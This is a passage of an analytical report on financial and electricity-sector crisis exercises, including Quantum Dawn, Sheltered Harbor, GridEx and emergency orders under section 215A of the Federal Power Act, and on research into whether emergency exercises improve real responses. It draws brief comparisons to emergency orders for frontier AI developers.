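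Quantum Dawn VIII, held on 4–6 November 2025, simulated a category 5 hurricane striking near New Jersey and Long Island, flooding data centres and keeping essential staff from their offices. A transatlantic communications cable was also severed. Ransomware then hit a fictional clearing house, ACME Clearing, and a foreign state claimed responsibility for both the cable and the ransomware.

The exercise was meant to test overlapping crises. The same people may have to restore a flooded site and investigate an attack, and a plan that relies on staff working from home fails if they have no power or telephone connection. Participants were comfortable with the storm but found the cable cut hardest. SIFMA attributed their worries about telecommunications and other outside infrastructure to dependencies that firms had not fully mapped, services concentrated in too few places, and a lack of testing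 between firms.

But some of the hardest decisions were already in the script. ACME disconnected itself to stop the ransomware from spreading, and DTCC then cut ACME off from the settlement system. The players dealt with the consequences without having to decide whether to disconnect a clearing house that everyone relied on.

### Polls as evidence

The most quotable results of the recent exercises come from polls. In Quantum Dawn VII, 75% of participants said they had already lost a critical supplier, 98% of firms said they had response and recovery plans for such suppliers, and 80% said their plans could cope with an outage of 24 hours or more. SIFMA took the last figure as a sign of "a high level of resiliency".

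The 98% figure is weak evidence that the plans work, because a firm can truthfully say yes even if nobody has opened its plan for three years. In the poll two years earlier, about 93% of institutions had a plan for recovering from ransomware, but only 69% had ever conducted or joined an exercise in doing so, according to SIFMA's *Quantum Dawn VI After-Action Report*. The 69% also includes any firms that did badly in their exercises.

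About 62% of those surveyed in 2023 worked in information security, business resilience or crisis management, the departments that normally write these plans, so they were judging their own work. They know the plans best but may not know whether a trader could work from one for a day. The poll was anonymous, which should have made people more candid but also prevents anyone from checking an answer against the firm's later performance. The firms had volunteered for the exercise and were probably better prepared than those that stayed away. SIFMA did not publish how many people answered.

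The wording of the questions also limits what the answers show about readiness for ransomware. In 2021, 97% said they could recover critical data within their target times "under normal circumstances", which do not include a ransomware attack. The 2023 question about outages used a threshold of 24 hours, although SIFMA itself warned that recovery from ransomware may take days or weeks. A firm that could manage for only 30 hours would count among the 80% and still have no plan for most of Mammoth's outage.

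A poll can still be useful if respondents report a specific fact that makes them look bad. In Quantum Dawn VIII, nearly two-thirds of participants were highly confident that their organisation could handle several crises at once, but only 35% reported having credentials that let essential staff through police lines to reach a data centre or office during an emergency. The main scheme that provided these credentials, the Corporate Emergency Access System, was also closing. The 35% figure is much more informative than the confidence figure, because having credentials is a matter of fact and few firms would have a reason to deny having them.

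Better evidence would come from switching a supplier off, even for an hour in a test environment, and counting the firms that could still trade. The American reports describe no such test for a whole industry. The closest is the technical day of Quantum Dawn IV, which measured how well teams blocked, detected and removed attackers, but the public report does not give the scores.

### The Hamilton exercises and Sheltered Harbor

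The Treasury leads a separate series called the Hamilton exercises. FS-ISAC's *Resilience* describes them as one-day tabletop exercises that the industry develops with the Treasury and other agencies, including law enforcement. Some involve the whole financial sector and others a single area, and the Treasury changes the scenario as needed. Regulators take part through a standing committee.

The Treasury publishes little about the results. When FedScoop asked about an exercise on whether a cyberattack could bring down the banking system, an official said who had coordinated it but declined to give further details (*Bank regulators briefed on Treasury-led cyber drill*).

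One exercise in the series had an unusually concrete result. In November 2014, hackers erased much of Sony Pictures' computer infrastructure, and a Hamilton exercise then considered a similar attack on the financial sector. According to Sheltered Harbor's *Norges Overview Deck* (2025), all of Sony's critical systems had failed, including the backups, and the company needed 27 days to restore basic operations. A film studio can survive such an outage, but a bank that could not tell customers their balances for that long might not, and customers of other banks could easily start withdrawing their money too.

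Banks, trade associations and clearing houses responded by setting up Sheltered Harbor, a non-profit organisation that wrote a standard for protecting account data. ABA Banking Journal's *FS-ISAC Announces New Cyber Resilience Initiative* (2016) reported its launch that November. Under the standard, each bank keeps an unalterable copy of its critical account data in a vault isolated from its own network. The bank controls the vault and chooses in advance a separate system where it could restore the data.

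If an attack disables the bank, it first tries its ordinary recovery plan. When that plan starts to miss its target times, a warning goes out and the bank prepares to activate the scheme. Once somebody authorises activation, the bank restores the account data on the separate system, and customers get access to their money while engineers keep repairing the main systems. Sheltered Harbor's published timeline includes this authorisation but does not specify who gives it. A bank would need to decide that beforehand, since activation means admitting that both its systems and its backups have failed.

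It is harder to establish how much credit the exercise deserves. The direct claim that the idea came from the Hamilton series comes from Sheltered Harbor, which made it ten years later in a presentation promoting the scheme. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Readout from a Treasury Spokesperson of the Administration’s Meeting with Financial Regulators* (2016) is more cautious. It credits more than a dozen public-private tabletop exercises with helping firms and the government to start taking "concrete steps", but does not name any of them. The claim is still fairly convincing, because the scheme followed within two years of the attack on Sony and is designed for exactly the failure that the exercise simulated.

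By June 2025 Sheltered Harbor had more than 150 participants and said it covered about 72% of US deposit accounts and 70% of retail brokerage assets. This is a far more tangible result than a recommendation to clarify roles. But the figures only measure how much of the industry has joined, so they can't be used to judge how quickly a customer would get cash.

Sheltered Harbor's board has approved closing the organisation after a decade of work, according to FS-ISAC's *Sheltered Harbor Announces Planned Wind-Down*. The standard will pass to FS-ISAC, where senior executives from member firms will manage it. The notice does not mention who, if anyone, will go on certifying that banks meet the standard. Without inspections, a bank's vault could deteriorate unnoticed until the bank needs it.

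The US Treasury leads the exercises but can't easily check whether anyone has acted on them. GAO found in 2020 that the Treasury did not track the progress of the industry's work on cyber risks or measure it against the industry's own goals. The Treasury generally agreed that it should, but replied that it had no power to require data from firms or from the financial regulators. It therefore relies on them to share the information voluntarily, although the regulators who attend the exercises have the power to check firms themselves.

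### Waking Shark II and SIMEX

Britain's best-known financial exercise, Waking Shark II, took place on 12 November 2013. It was a desktop exercise for investment banks, the firms that run market infrastructure, and the authorities. In the scenario, a hostile state attacked London's wholesale markets over three days. The attackers flooded websites with traffic and wiped computers, and later problems affected prices, clearing and payments. Several kinds of share contract expired together on the last day. Trading is heavy at such times, and a wrong price does more damage than usual.

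The Bank of England published a report on the exercise in February 2014. The Bank judged that firms had shared information and coordinated successfully, but found that no single industry body managed communications across the sector. It recommended that the industry consider appointing one. Even when banks have a committee to join, they can still be unsure which statement to believe if several groups issue them.

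The Bank also reminded firms to report major incidents to their regulators as soon as possible, and pointed out that cyberattacks are crimes they should report to the police. A security team has to remember to do this in the middle of an attack. Britain had split its main financial regulator in two seven months earlier, so the largest banks now had to inform both the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. The report did not give notification times, so readers cannot tell whether firms reported late or not at all.

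Later British exercises are called SIMEX, short for simulation exercise. In SIMEX 18, on 9 November 2018, major firms joined the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority to practise responding to a serious disruption. The Bank has published much less about these exercises than SIFMA has about Quantum Dawn, so they add little public evidence on whether reporting has improved.

Coordination, at least, has visibly changed. By Quantum Dawn V, in 2019, Britain had a Financial Sector Cyber Collaboration Centre, which does part of the job that the 2014 report described. SIFMA listed it alongside the Bank and the Treasury among the organisations with a role in the response. Real attacks in the intervening years may have contributed as much to its creation as the exercises did.

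### Closing a market before it opens

Deciding whether to close a stock market is a good test of an emergency arrangement because the decision has a known deadline. The regular session in New York opens at 9:30 a.m., and unless someone acts overnight, trading starts then even if officials and executives are still discussing what to do.

An exchange can halt trading on its own market. The New York Stock Exchange did so for more than three hours on 8 July 2015 because of a technical fault, while other exchanges went on trading the same shares. The SEC can suspend all US share trading for up to 90 days under the Securities Exchange Act, but it must first notify the president, and the president must reply that he does not disapprove. A decision to close the whole market overnight therefore requires either agreement among rival exchanges or that reply from the president.

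SIFMA's Market Response Committee, which made the decision in Quantum Dawn 2, cannot close the markets itself. It brings together the firms that would have to trade, and its view would carry a lot of weight, but the exchanges or the SEC would still have to act on it. SIFMA's *Quantum Dawn 2* (2013) stated that the committee "was able to reach the decision to close the markets". SIFMA's 2020 account of the series described the exercise more modestly, as a test of procedures that would "inform the decision". The 2013 report does not mention any exchange or official putting the committee's decision into effect.

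The authorities have decided in advance how to respond to some events. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes, unless the fall happens at 3:25 p.m. or later. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These rules stopped trading four times in March 2020 without anyone having to convene a committee. They work because everyone can see the index and agrees on what it means.

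A cyberattack provides no such number, so the committee would need to learn from the clearing house whether settlement was still failing and whether it could reconstruct who owned what. Exchanges would have to confirm that their prices were genuine, and brokers would have to confirm that they could connect. Closing the market prevents investors who need cash from selling and may frighten others, but opening it on false records adds another day's trades to the trades that firms already have to untangle. Quantum Dawn 2 led to a recommendation for better guidelines on judging when an attack threatens the whole system, which suggests that players had found this hard.

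The overnight settlement failure from Quantum Dawn III shows how evaluators could time the whole sequence:

| New York time | Event | What an evaluator could record |
|---|---|---|
| 4 p.m. | Trading ends; the day's reports look normal | Starting point |
| Evening | Settlements begin to fail | When the clearing house notices, and when it first tells the SEC |
| Overnight | The industry committee meets | Who joins, what they know, and when they make a recommendation |
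| Before 9:30 a.m. | The exchanges or the SEC decide | How much time is left before the opening |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens or stays closed | How many firms have heard the decision |

The notification time is the interval between the two times in the second row. The rest of the night consists of the time people took to decide and the time they took to tell everyone. A decision at 9:20 a.m. might be correct but too late to help a broker whose customers' orders are already in the queue.

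The exchanges faced this problem as Hurricane Sandy approached in October 2012. On Sunday the 28th, the New York Stock Exchange planned to close its trading floor and trade electronically the next day. The deadline forced a final decision, but only late that evening, after discussions with brokers and regulators, did the exchanges decide to close the whole stock market. It did not reopen until Wednesday.

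Quantum Dawn 2 provides less evidence about this than it could have. The planners designed the attacks to force a closure by the end of the day, so the exercise showed that the committee could agree to close a market when it had almost no alternative. It did not show whether the committee would close a market too early, or keep it open when a closure was unnecessary. The exercise also compressed several trading days into six hours, so the time players took cannot be compared directly with a real night. SIFMA's public summary gives no decision times. According to Mondo Visione's *SIFMA Announces Key Findings Of Quantum Dawn 2* (2013), only participants received the full report.

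Officials need only a good reason to doubt the records to close a market, but before reopening it they need evidence that the records are right, and every broker must be able to connect again. The opening time still helps, because officials can choose between Tuesday and Wednesday morning instead of aiming for "as soon as possible". The organisers of Quantum Dawn 2 had included readiness to reopen among their goals, and they advised the industry to make its procedures for closing and reopening permanent.

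The Bank of England has used a similar deadline in its cyber stress tests. Banks work out on paper whether, after an attack, they could complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due. This standard is clearer than "recover quickly", but the banks are estimating their recovery times rather than measuring them.

Withdrawing an AI model has no such deadline. If nobody decides, the model stays available, and there is no opening time at which everyone can see that the decision is late. Organisers of an AI exercise would have to invent a deadline, for example by announcing that an attacker will use the model again at 6 a.m.

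US stock markets may lose some of their overnight pause as share trading moves towards longer hours, with a 23-hour day in prospect. A SIFMA survey released in November 2026 found gaps in firms' readiness for the change. A committee deciding whether the market opens now has from 4 p.m. until 9:30 the next morning. With a 23-hour trading day, it could have only one hour in which nobody is trading.

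## Electricity exercises that rehearse government emergency orders

The US Secretary of Energy can order power companies to take emergency measures during an attack on the grid, whereas officials who want to close the US stock market overnight largely depend on rival exchanges agreeing to it. Company heads and officials have talked through the use of the secretary's power in an exercise called GridEx. A lot can go wrong as an order passes from Washington to an engineer who can carry it out, possibly while the telephones are down.

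### GridEx

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit organisation, writes and enforces technical rules for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its clearing house for security information, the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), runs the GridEx exercise every two years. In the first part, called distributed play, power companies and their partners work from their own workplaces and use their own emergency plans to respond to a simulated attack. In the second part, the executive tabletop, company heads and senior officials discuss decisions that no single operator could make.

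GridEx VIII held its distributed play on 18 and 19 November 2025 and its tabletop on 20 November. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities. SecurityWeek attributed the increase partly to new ways of participating. Daniel Graham, the chief security and compliance officer of a North Dakota power cooperative, mentions tabletop tools and a package called GridEx-in-a-Box. Some of the organisations may therefore have only held a discussion and not tested a control room under pressure.

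The GridEx VIII scenario involved a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). A hostile state was behind the attack. In one part, several drones targeted a transformer station and a nuclear power station's switchyard, Utility Dive reported. NERC released its lessons-learned report on 2 March 2026, and the next exercise is due in 2027 (American Public Power Association).

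Executives and officials can use the tabletop to check whether they agree on who signs an emergency order, and operators can use distributed play to check whether they can carry it out. But the 2025 tabletop took place the day after distributed play ended, so operators could not have tried out any order the executives agreed on.

### The power in section 215A

Congress created the power in December 2015 by adding section 215A to the Federal Power Act. The Energy Secretary can use it only after the president provides a written determination identifying a "grid security emergency". Under the U.S. Code, the cause must be a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that disables electronics), a geomagnetic storm caused by the sun, or a physical attack. Hurricanes and heatwaves do not qualify, even if they cause widespread outages. The event must also significantly harm the reliability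 of critical parts of the grid, but the president can act while the danger is still imminent.

The president must promptly notify the relevant committees of Congress. The Secretary can then order, without advance notice or a hearing, any measures he or she judges necessary to protect or restore reliability. The order can apply to NERC, the regional bodies that enforce its standards, or any company that owns, operates or uses critical grid equipment in the United States.

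Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the companies and bodies that could receive it, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), other federal agencies, and the authorities in Canada and Mexico. The Secretary must also consult the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, through which power company executives deal with the government. The Energy Department's procedures, in eCFR's *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018), add E-ISAC and the nuclear regulator. Consultation is required only as far as the urgency allows, so in a fast enough attack the Secretary could probably issue an order without consulting anybody.

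An order lasts at most 15 days. The Secretary can reissue it for up to 15 days at a time, but the president must make a new written determination each time. A company can petition to end an order early by showing that the emergency is over and that it has done enough of what the order required.

The company pays at first. If its costs were substantial and prudent, and it can't reasonably recover them through its rates or market prices, FERC must set up a way for it to do so. Electricity customers would presumably pay in the end. FERC judges afterwards whether the costs were prudent, so a company would have to act without knowing whether it will get all its money back. If the equipment supplies a designated critical defence facility, the facility's owner or operator bears the full additional cost instead.

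A company that breaks a federal reliability rule because an emergency order required it to has not committed a violation. This protection does not bar lawsuits against a company that carried out the order with gross negligence.

### Writing the order before the attack

Congress did not specify what an order would require a company to do. Paul Stockton, a former assistant secretary of defense, argued in *Resilience for Grid Security Emergencies* (2018) that officials should work this out before an attack. He proposed that the Department of Energy and the power companies jointly write template orders, which officials could adjust to the circumstances. Each company could then plan and practise carrying out the orders.

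Under the department's procedures, much work would otherwise remain after the president's determination arrives. An internal council chaired by the Deputy Secretary holds at least one emergency meeting, assigns people to consult the industry, sets up temporary groups to develop recommendations, and presents the results to the Secretary, who then issues the order. The Secretary can choose a faster route, but the procedures set no time limit for any step. The department explained in the Federal Register (2018) that orders would aim to deal with threats as quickly and efficiently as possible. It published that explanation about 19 months after Congress's deadline for the procedures.

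Stockton divides an emergency into three phases, which may overlap, and suggests measures for each. The table's last column gives examples of what an engineer would need to know before acting on the measures.

| Phase | Measures Stockton suggests | What the wording would need to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Attack is imminent | Staff emergency centres, move crews and supplies into position, run extra generation | Which companies must act, from when, and for how long |
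| Attack is under way | Cut off some customers to prevent a wider collapse; keep supplying military bases, hospitals and water systems | How much demand to cut, where, and which customers to spare |
| Restoration is under way | Move replacement transformers | Whose transformers move, where they go, and who arranges transport |

Stockton suggested starting with measures against an imminent attack because they are the easiest to write. Utilities already take similar precautions before hurricanes, and most of these do little or no harm if the storm turns back to sea.

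Cutting off customers is much harder. An operator usually does it by switching off a line, which disconnects everyone on it, and a hospital may share its line with thousands of homes. If the order were to "protect essential customers", the operator would have to decide who is essential and how much demand to cut. The operator could carry out an order to cut 300 megawatts in a named area within ten minutes while sparing the lines on an attached list, but that order could be out of date on arrival if the attackers had disabled another substation in the meantime. A good template would probably specify the result and the priorities but leave the switching to the operators.

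The priorities themselves are not ready. After GridEx VIII, NERC recommended that US and Canadian defence installations work with the industry towards a shared understanding of how much reliability defence-critical infrastructure requires, according to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*. Congress had told the Energy Secretary to designate the critical US defence facilities by mid-2016. But to write a sensible order to keep a base supplied, officials also need to know how much power it needs and how long its own generators would last.

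Utilities also have a reason to want the government to make these choices. Stockton noted that they already have extensive plans of their own, and that NERC can fine most large US power companies that fail to take emergency action. A federal order would also give them legal protection and help them recover their costs. If an attack leaves too little power for everyone, someone must decide, for example, whether a military base keeps its supply while a suburb loses it. Stockton thought government officials, and ultimately the president, should make that decision and provide political cover for the companies that carry it out.

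Templates would also change what an exercise can test. An exercise that starts with a finished order skips the drafting, which may well be the slowest step. If officials have to write the order during the exercise, the players learn how long drafting takes but may not have time to find out whether the order works. Organisers would therefore need to try both approaches.

### Getting the order to the control room

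Under its procedures, the department sends an order by the quickest means available. It tries to use existing channels, such as the coordinating council and E-ISAC, and to declassify what it can so that more people can read the order.

GridEx VIII exposed a weakness in this route. NERC recommended that the council and the reliability coordinators improve how they communicate so they can keep coordinating in a large emergency. Reliability coordinators monitor the grid across a wide area and can direct the companies within it. The council connects the government with executives, who don't operate the grid themselves. If the council can't pass an order to the coordinators, the companies may receive it late or in conflicting versions.

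Communication had also been a problem in 2023. That year's tabletop led to recommendations on keeping voice and data links working and on coordination between federal governments and the industry, Daily Energy Insider reported. Participants met again in March 2024 and agreed on the recommendations, and E-ISAC began work on an action plan. Manny Cancel, who then led E-ISAC, told reporters that lessons were useless unless people applied them, and that several companies had already begun to do so.

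The recommendations from the two exercises differ, so the arrangements may have improved between them. The earlier recommendations were partly about whether the lines would work at all, while the later one was about coordination between particular organisations. As with Cyber Storm, numbers would make improvement easier to judge, such as how many reliability coordinators received a test order and how many minutes it took.

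An operator also has to know that the order is real. Stockton warned that attackers might disrupt the telephone and internet systems that utilities use to coordinate with the department, and might spread disinformation at the same time. They could also send a false order. An operator who gets a call from somebody claiming to represent the Energy Secretary and telling them to black out part of a city has good reason to hesitate, because obeying a false order would cause an outage the attackers want, but ignoring a real one could let the blackout spread.

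The department's procedures give the recipient no way to check that an order is genuine. Sending orders through E-ISAC helps because utilities already deal with it, but only while E-ISAC's channels are secure. The department and the operator could agree beforehand on a code, or on a phone number that the operator keeps on paper and calls to confirm the order. Either check would take a few minutes, and an exercise could include a forged order to see whether operators use the check.

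Secrecy could cause delay even earlier, when officials consult companies before issuing emergency measures. Section 215A provides for temporary access to classified information for key staff of companies subject to an order, but this access seems to depend on the measures having already been issued. A company that officials want to consult about a classified threat would therefore still need someone with a clearance. Congress told the Secretary to help companies obtain clearances faster, which should reduce the problem if the person with the clearance is on duty.

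### Orders that engineers cannot carry out

The department evidently expected that some orders would not work as written. Under its procedures, a company is to seek clarification immediately if an order is too unclear to implement, or conflicts with existing regulations or the grid's technical limits. The company must send its request to the Secretary in writing, and the department will post it online, subject to its disclosure rules.

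The Secretary can suspend the order while considering the request but does not have to. A company could therefore remain bound by an order it can't carry out, waiting for a written answer while the attack continues. The department can also demand a detailed account of what the company did and take enforcement action if it failed to comply. In practice, a sensible official would discuss the problem with the company by phone. An exercise should establish which official would do this, and whether they can change the order's wording themselves or must reach the Secretary first.

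The drones in GridEx VIII showed how the law can limit a utility's response. Kimberly Mielcarek, a vice president at NERC, told Utility Dive that utilities can detect drones near their equipment but can deal with them only once they are safely on the ground, "which is often too late". The Federal Aviation Administration treats a drone like any other aircraft and grants very few exceptions. Participants also complained that different agencies gave different guidance on which laws applied and which technology participants could legally use.

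If the Energy Secretary ordered a utility to defend a transformer station against drones, the utility might have to break federal aviation law to obey. The liability protections in section 215A cover rules under the Federal Power Act and, through an older section of the same law, environmental rules, but they don't mention aviation law. A lawyer who saw a draft of the order could find this problem in an afternoon, but during an attack the utility might find it only when its staff refused to act.

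NERC recommended that the US and Canadian governments work with the industry to identify legal ways of countering drones, and clarify what help the governments can offer. Charlie O'Connell, of the airspace security company Fortem Technologies, told Utility Dive that a defence act signed in December 2025 created a framework for state and local police to detect and stop dangerous drones. Congress would have been working on that act well before the exercise, so GridEx probably had little influence on it. The act also means that the police may be the right people to respond to drones, and the Energy Secretary can't command them under section 215A.

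The legal text, Stockton's analysis and the gaps that GridEx exposed support the conclusion that a legal emergency power is usable only if government and industry have agreed on wording that engineers can execute. The evidence would be stronger with a recorded trial in which operators received an order and tried to follow it as written. The main recommendations that NERC publicised after the 2023 and 2025 exercises concern communication, markets, defence sites and drones, and do not include the result of any such trial.

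### Emergency orders in real use

Apparently no president has ever declared a grid security emergency. The Energy Department issues real emergency orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, an older power that the Secretary can use without a presidential declaration. The department's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Due to Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) describes an emergency order that the Secretary issued on 21 August 2026 to stabilise the mid-Atlantic grid and reduce the risk of blackouts.

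Grid operators have often requested such orders themselves, and when they do, they help define what the order should permit. In April 2025 President Trump told the department to speed up the process for cases where a grid operator expects to have to cut power to prevent a complete failure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. Officials and operators are therefore getting real practice with emergency orders, but under much easier conditions, because the strain is often predictable, the telephones work and nobody is forging messages.

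The older power also gives companies reason to be wary. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) argues that the Trump administration has used authority designed for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring ageing coal plants. Emergency orders can also last a long time, and the Congressional Research Service describes one case in which they were in effect from June 2017 to March 2019. Companies have less reason to help officials write a workable emergency order if they expect officials to use it for some other policy.

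Section 215A is harder to stretch in this way because it requires a specific kind of attack or solar storm, a report to Congress, and a new presidential determination every 15 days, though there is no limit on renewals. Companies could reasonably ask for each template to specify when officials may use it, although Stockton wanted the president to keep some flexibility in deciding what counts as an emergency.

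Utility staff could also confuse one kind of federal emergency with another. Five days after the mid-Atlantic order, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) invoked a different law, on international economic emergencies. The Department of Energy's *CESER Holds Industry Engagement Webinar Covering Recent Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) describes that measure as protection against foreign adversaries and other national security risks. Staff could now hear of three kinds of federal emergency affecting the grid, each with its own legal basis and procedures. An order should probably state in its first line which law it relies on.

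### Whether the lesson carries over to a new industry

Electricity may be an unusually easy case. Regulators have supervised power companies for decades, and binding standards already require many of them to rehearse. Graham cites one standard that requires companies to test their incident response plans at least every 15 months and another with a 36-month limit. Power companies also use similar equipment, face the same physical constraints and share terms for actions such as shedding load, so a template written for one utility should need only modest changes for the next. Frontier AI developers have a much shorter history of regulation, and each has built its own systems.

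This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could copy the grid's templates, but a weaker reason to doubt that a new industry needs its own. The wording of an order matters more when an industry is less standardised. Grid operators share training, so an experienced one knows roughly what officials mean by shedding load, even if the order is vague. Staff at an AI developer ordered to "suspend dangerous capabilities" would have no comparable standard practice to fall back on, and two companies could easily do quite different things.

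Much of the difficulty is administrative rather than physical. The government and the companies still have to settle who signs the order, how the recipient confirms it, whom to call if it can't be carried out, who pays and when it ends. The long history of utility regulation helps with payment, because FERC can let a utility recover its costs through the rates it charges. An AI developer has no regulated rates, so the government would have to find another way to settle who pays or expect a dispute over compensation.

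On the other hand, emergency orders should be easier to word for frontier AI because there are only a few developers. Officials could agree on separate wording with each of them, whereas an order to the grid might have to suit hundreds of companies.

Stockton pointed out that the Energy Secretary can issue section 215A orders only to power companies, although many power stations need a steady supply of natural gas and repair crews need working communications. A utility may receive a clear order to generate more power and be unable to obey because a pipeline company has no gas to deliver. An order to an AI developer could have a similar gap if it does not reach the cloud companies that resell the developer's models.

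## Whether exercises predict or improve real emergency response

Most research on whether emergency exercises work comes from hospitals and public health agencies. They rehearse often, and a few have responded to a real disaster within weeks of an exercise. They also share problems with other industries, such as reaching people at night, agreeing who is in charge, and getting outside organisations to do what the plan assumes.

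An exercise predicts emergency response well if the organisations that do badly in it also do badly in a real emergency. It improves the response if they then do better than they would have done without it. Improving the response can make the prediction wrong. For example, if an exercise exposes a dead telephone number and somebody corrects it, the predicted failure never happens. If the real emergency goes wrong in exactly the way the exercise did, the exercise predicted the response accurately but did little to improve it.

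### What researchers have measured

*The impacts of disaster exercises on participants* noted in 1999 that researchers generally assumed exercises were beneficial, although few studies had confirmed it. Many more studies exist now, but most don't measure the response to a real emergency. Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017), in *What is The Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?*, reviewed 86 studies, about three-quarters of them from the United States. Participants typically knew more about their plans afterwards and felt more competent and confident, and organisations mostly reported finding gaps. Only a few studies looked at later emergencies, and the review could not establish whether the gains lasted.

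People know a plan better just after spending a day exercising it, but what they remember 18 months later matters more, and researchers rarely check. A 2020 review, *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, found 45 studies that recorded participants' reactions to training or exercises, mostly straight afterwards. Only one study of an exercise asked its participants again later.

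The methods for evaluating exercises are also largely untested. Beerens and Tehler (2016), in *Scoping the field of disaster exercise evaluation*, found that research on the subject was scattered. Beerens (2021), in *Improving disaster response evaluations*, reports that it consisted of 43 papers, of which more than half referred to no previous exercise or incident and most offered no evidence that their methods worked. A 2023 review, *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, also found that the effectiveness of these methods was unknown. A high score is hard to interpret if nobody has checked that high scorers respond better in real emergencies.

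Newer research has added little to the evidence. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence on how to design a good exercise and found 15 usable studies. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of a standard quality checklist.

The most rigorous studies concern training for individual skills. *Preparing medical first responders for crises* (Baetzner, Wespi and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 55 studies of disaster training for paramedics, nurses, doctors and students. Fourteen were randomised trials, while 35 tested a single group before and after training. Fewer than a third observed performance, and the rest relied on knowledge tests or self-ratings. In one trial, researchers gave 292 paramedics a lecture on triage (sorting casualties by urgency), a memory aid, both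 or neither. All the groups that received help sorted casualties more accurately in a test, and the two given the memory aid improved most.

This is good evidence that people can learn triage. It is less informative about joint exercises, because many of the decisions in them have no clear correct answer. Researchers can count how many casualties a paramedic sorted correctly, but they can't easily score a decision to close a stock market.

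### Studies that timed the response

In *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, Schumacher, Senhaji and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing an emergency arrangement. Four Swiss hospital pharmacies each went through two simulated disasters, 4 to 14 months apart. The chief pharmacist prepared each one in secret, and staff learned of it a few minutes before it began. Assessors had a list of expected actions for each step.

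The pharmacies completed 69% of those actions the first time and 84% the second. The average time to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. The 23-minute average is less reliable than it looks because it covers only three pharmacies, one of which took 50 minutes, and leaves out a fourth that never formed a team.

Three of the pharmacies had no disaster plan before the first exercise and wrote one after it. The fourth already had a plan and assembled its team in five minutes both times, so having a plan probably explains much of the faster times. But the fourth pharmacy also completed 71% of expected actions in the first exercise and 85% in the second, a gain much like the others', which suggests that practice helped too. An easier second scenario could have had the same effect, because every pharmacy faced a road accident first and a terrorist attack second, and there was no comparison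 group that skipped the first exercise.

*Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) describes unannounced tests of New York hospitals. In each test, an actor walked into an emergency department and described symptoms and recent travel that suggested measles or MERS, a dangerous respiratory disease. At most two hospital employees knew about the visit in advance. The hospital passed if staff gave the actor a mask and moved them to a separate room.

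Hospitals passed 78% of the 95 drills. The median time from arrival to isolation was 8.5 minutes, and the longest was 57. Not asking about travel was a likely cause of failure. Staff masked and isolated the patient 88% of the time when they asked about travel, and 21% of the time when they did not. That finding is far more useful to a hospital than advice to improve awareness of infectious disease. The study measured readiness but did not test whether the drills improved it.

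Comparisons like these depend on using the same measure more than once. *Combining performance and outcome indicators can be used in a standardized way* describes two simulated aircraft accidents, in 2008 and 2010, that evaluators scored on the same scale. Command at the scene scored 3 points in the first and 15 in the second. Reporting only that command had "improved" would have left out the size of the difference.

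### Manchester, two months after an exercise

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena in England. Local health services had held two exercises that March. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly commanders. Exercise Socrates simulated a bombing and shooting at Manchester airport in real time, with 187 casualties. Both used a new, unfinished plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take.

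Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to attacks, nearly all of them in Manchester. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. Of 18 measures of training, performance and resources, the two groups differed on only one, with exercise participants rating their own training higher. Participants rated their own response at 4.06 on average and non-participants at 3.94, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

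The paper nevertheless claims "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. This claim is too strong, because the evidence consists of people's own accounts and several of the researchers worked for Public Health England, which had helped with the exercises. But the survey may understate the benefit, because staff who had missed the exercises worked beside colleagues who had attended, and some told those colleagues they were glad of the help.

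The interviews are more convincing than the ratings because they describe particular decisions. One participant said commanders would not have chosen to follow the unfinished plan without the results from Socrates. The plan saved time on the night because ambulance controllers did not have to telephone each hospital to ask how many patients it could take. A clinician described keeping operating theatres free for head injuries, which they had learned to do in the exercise. Readers could still doubt these accounts, since people like to find a purpose in their training, but the accounts at least describe how the exercise could have made a difference.

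Socrates also seems to have been more useful than Elsa, the tabletop exercise. Among participants, 86% said Socrates had affected their ability to respond, compared with 38% for Elsa. Only 13 people in the survey had attended Elsa, so the difference is suggestive at best.

Other exercises in the same city had much less effect. The public inquiry into the bombing found that police had known from earlier exercises, including one in May 2016, that an attack could overwhelm the duty officer in their control room. They had not fixed the problem by the night of the bombing a year later, when the officer was overwhelmed and the fire service did not reach the arena for more than two hours.

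### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

Hurricane Pam was a fictional storm that officials used in July 2004 to plan for the flooding of New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. The common description of Pam as a warning that everybody ignored is only partly fair.

*Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate homeland security committee's 2006 report on Katrina, traces the exercise to a near miss in 1998. Louisiana asked FEMA for money in 2000, received it in 2004 and had to spend it by the end of September. Emergency planners normally write a plan, train people to use it and then hold an exercise. Beriwal (2006), in *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, testified that this takes two and a half to four and a half years. Her company, which ran the workshops, had 53 days to prepare the first one. So more than 300 officials spent eight days writing the plan as they worked through the scenario.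 Nobody trained on the plan or tested it before Katrina.

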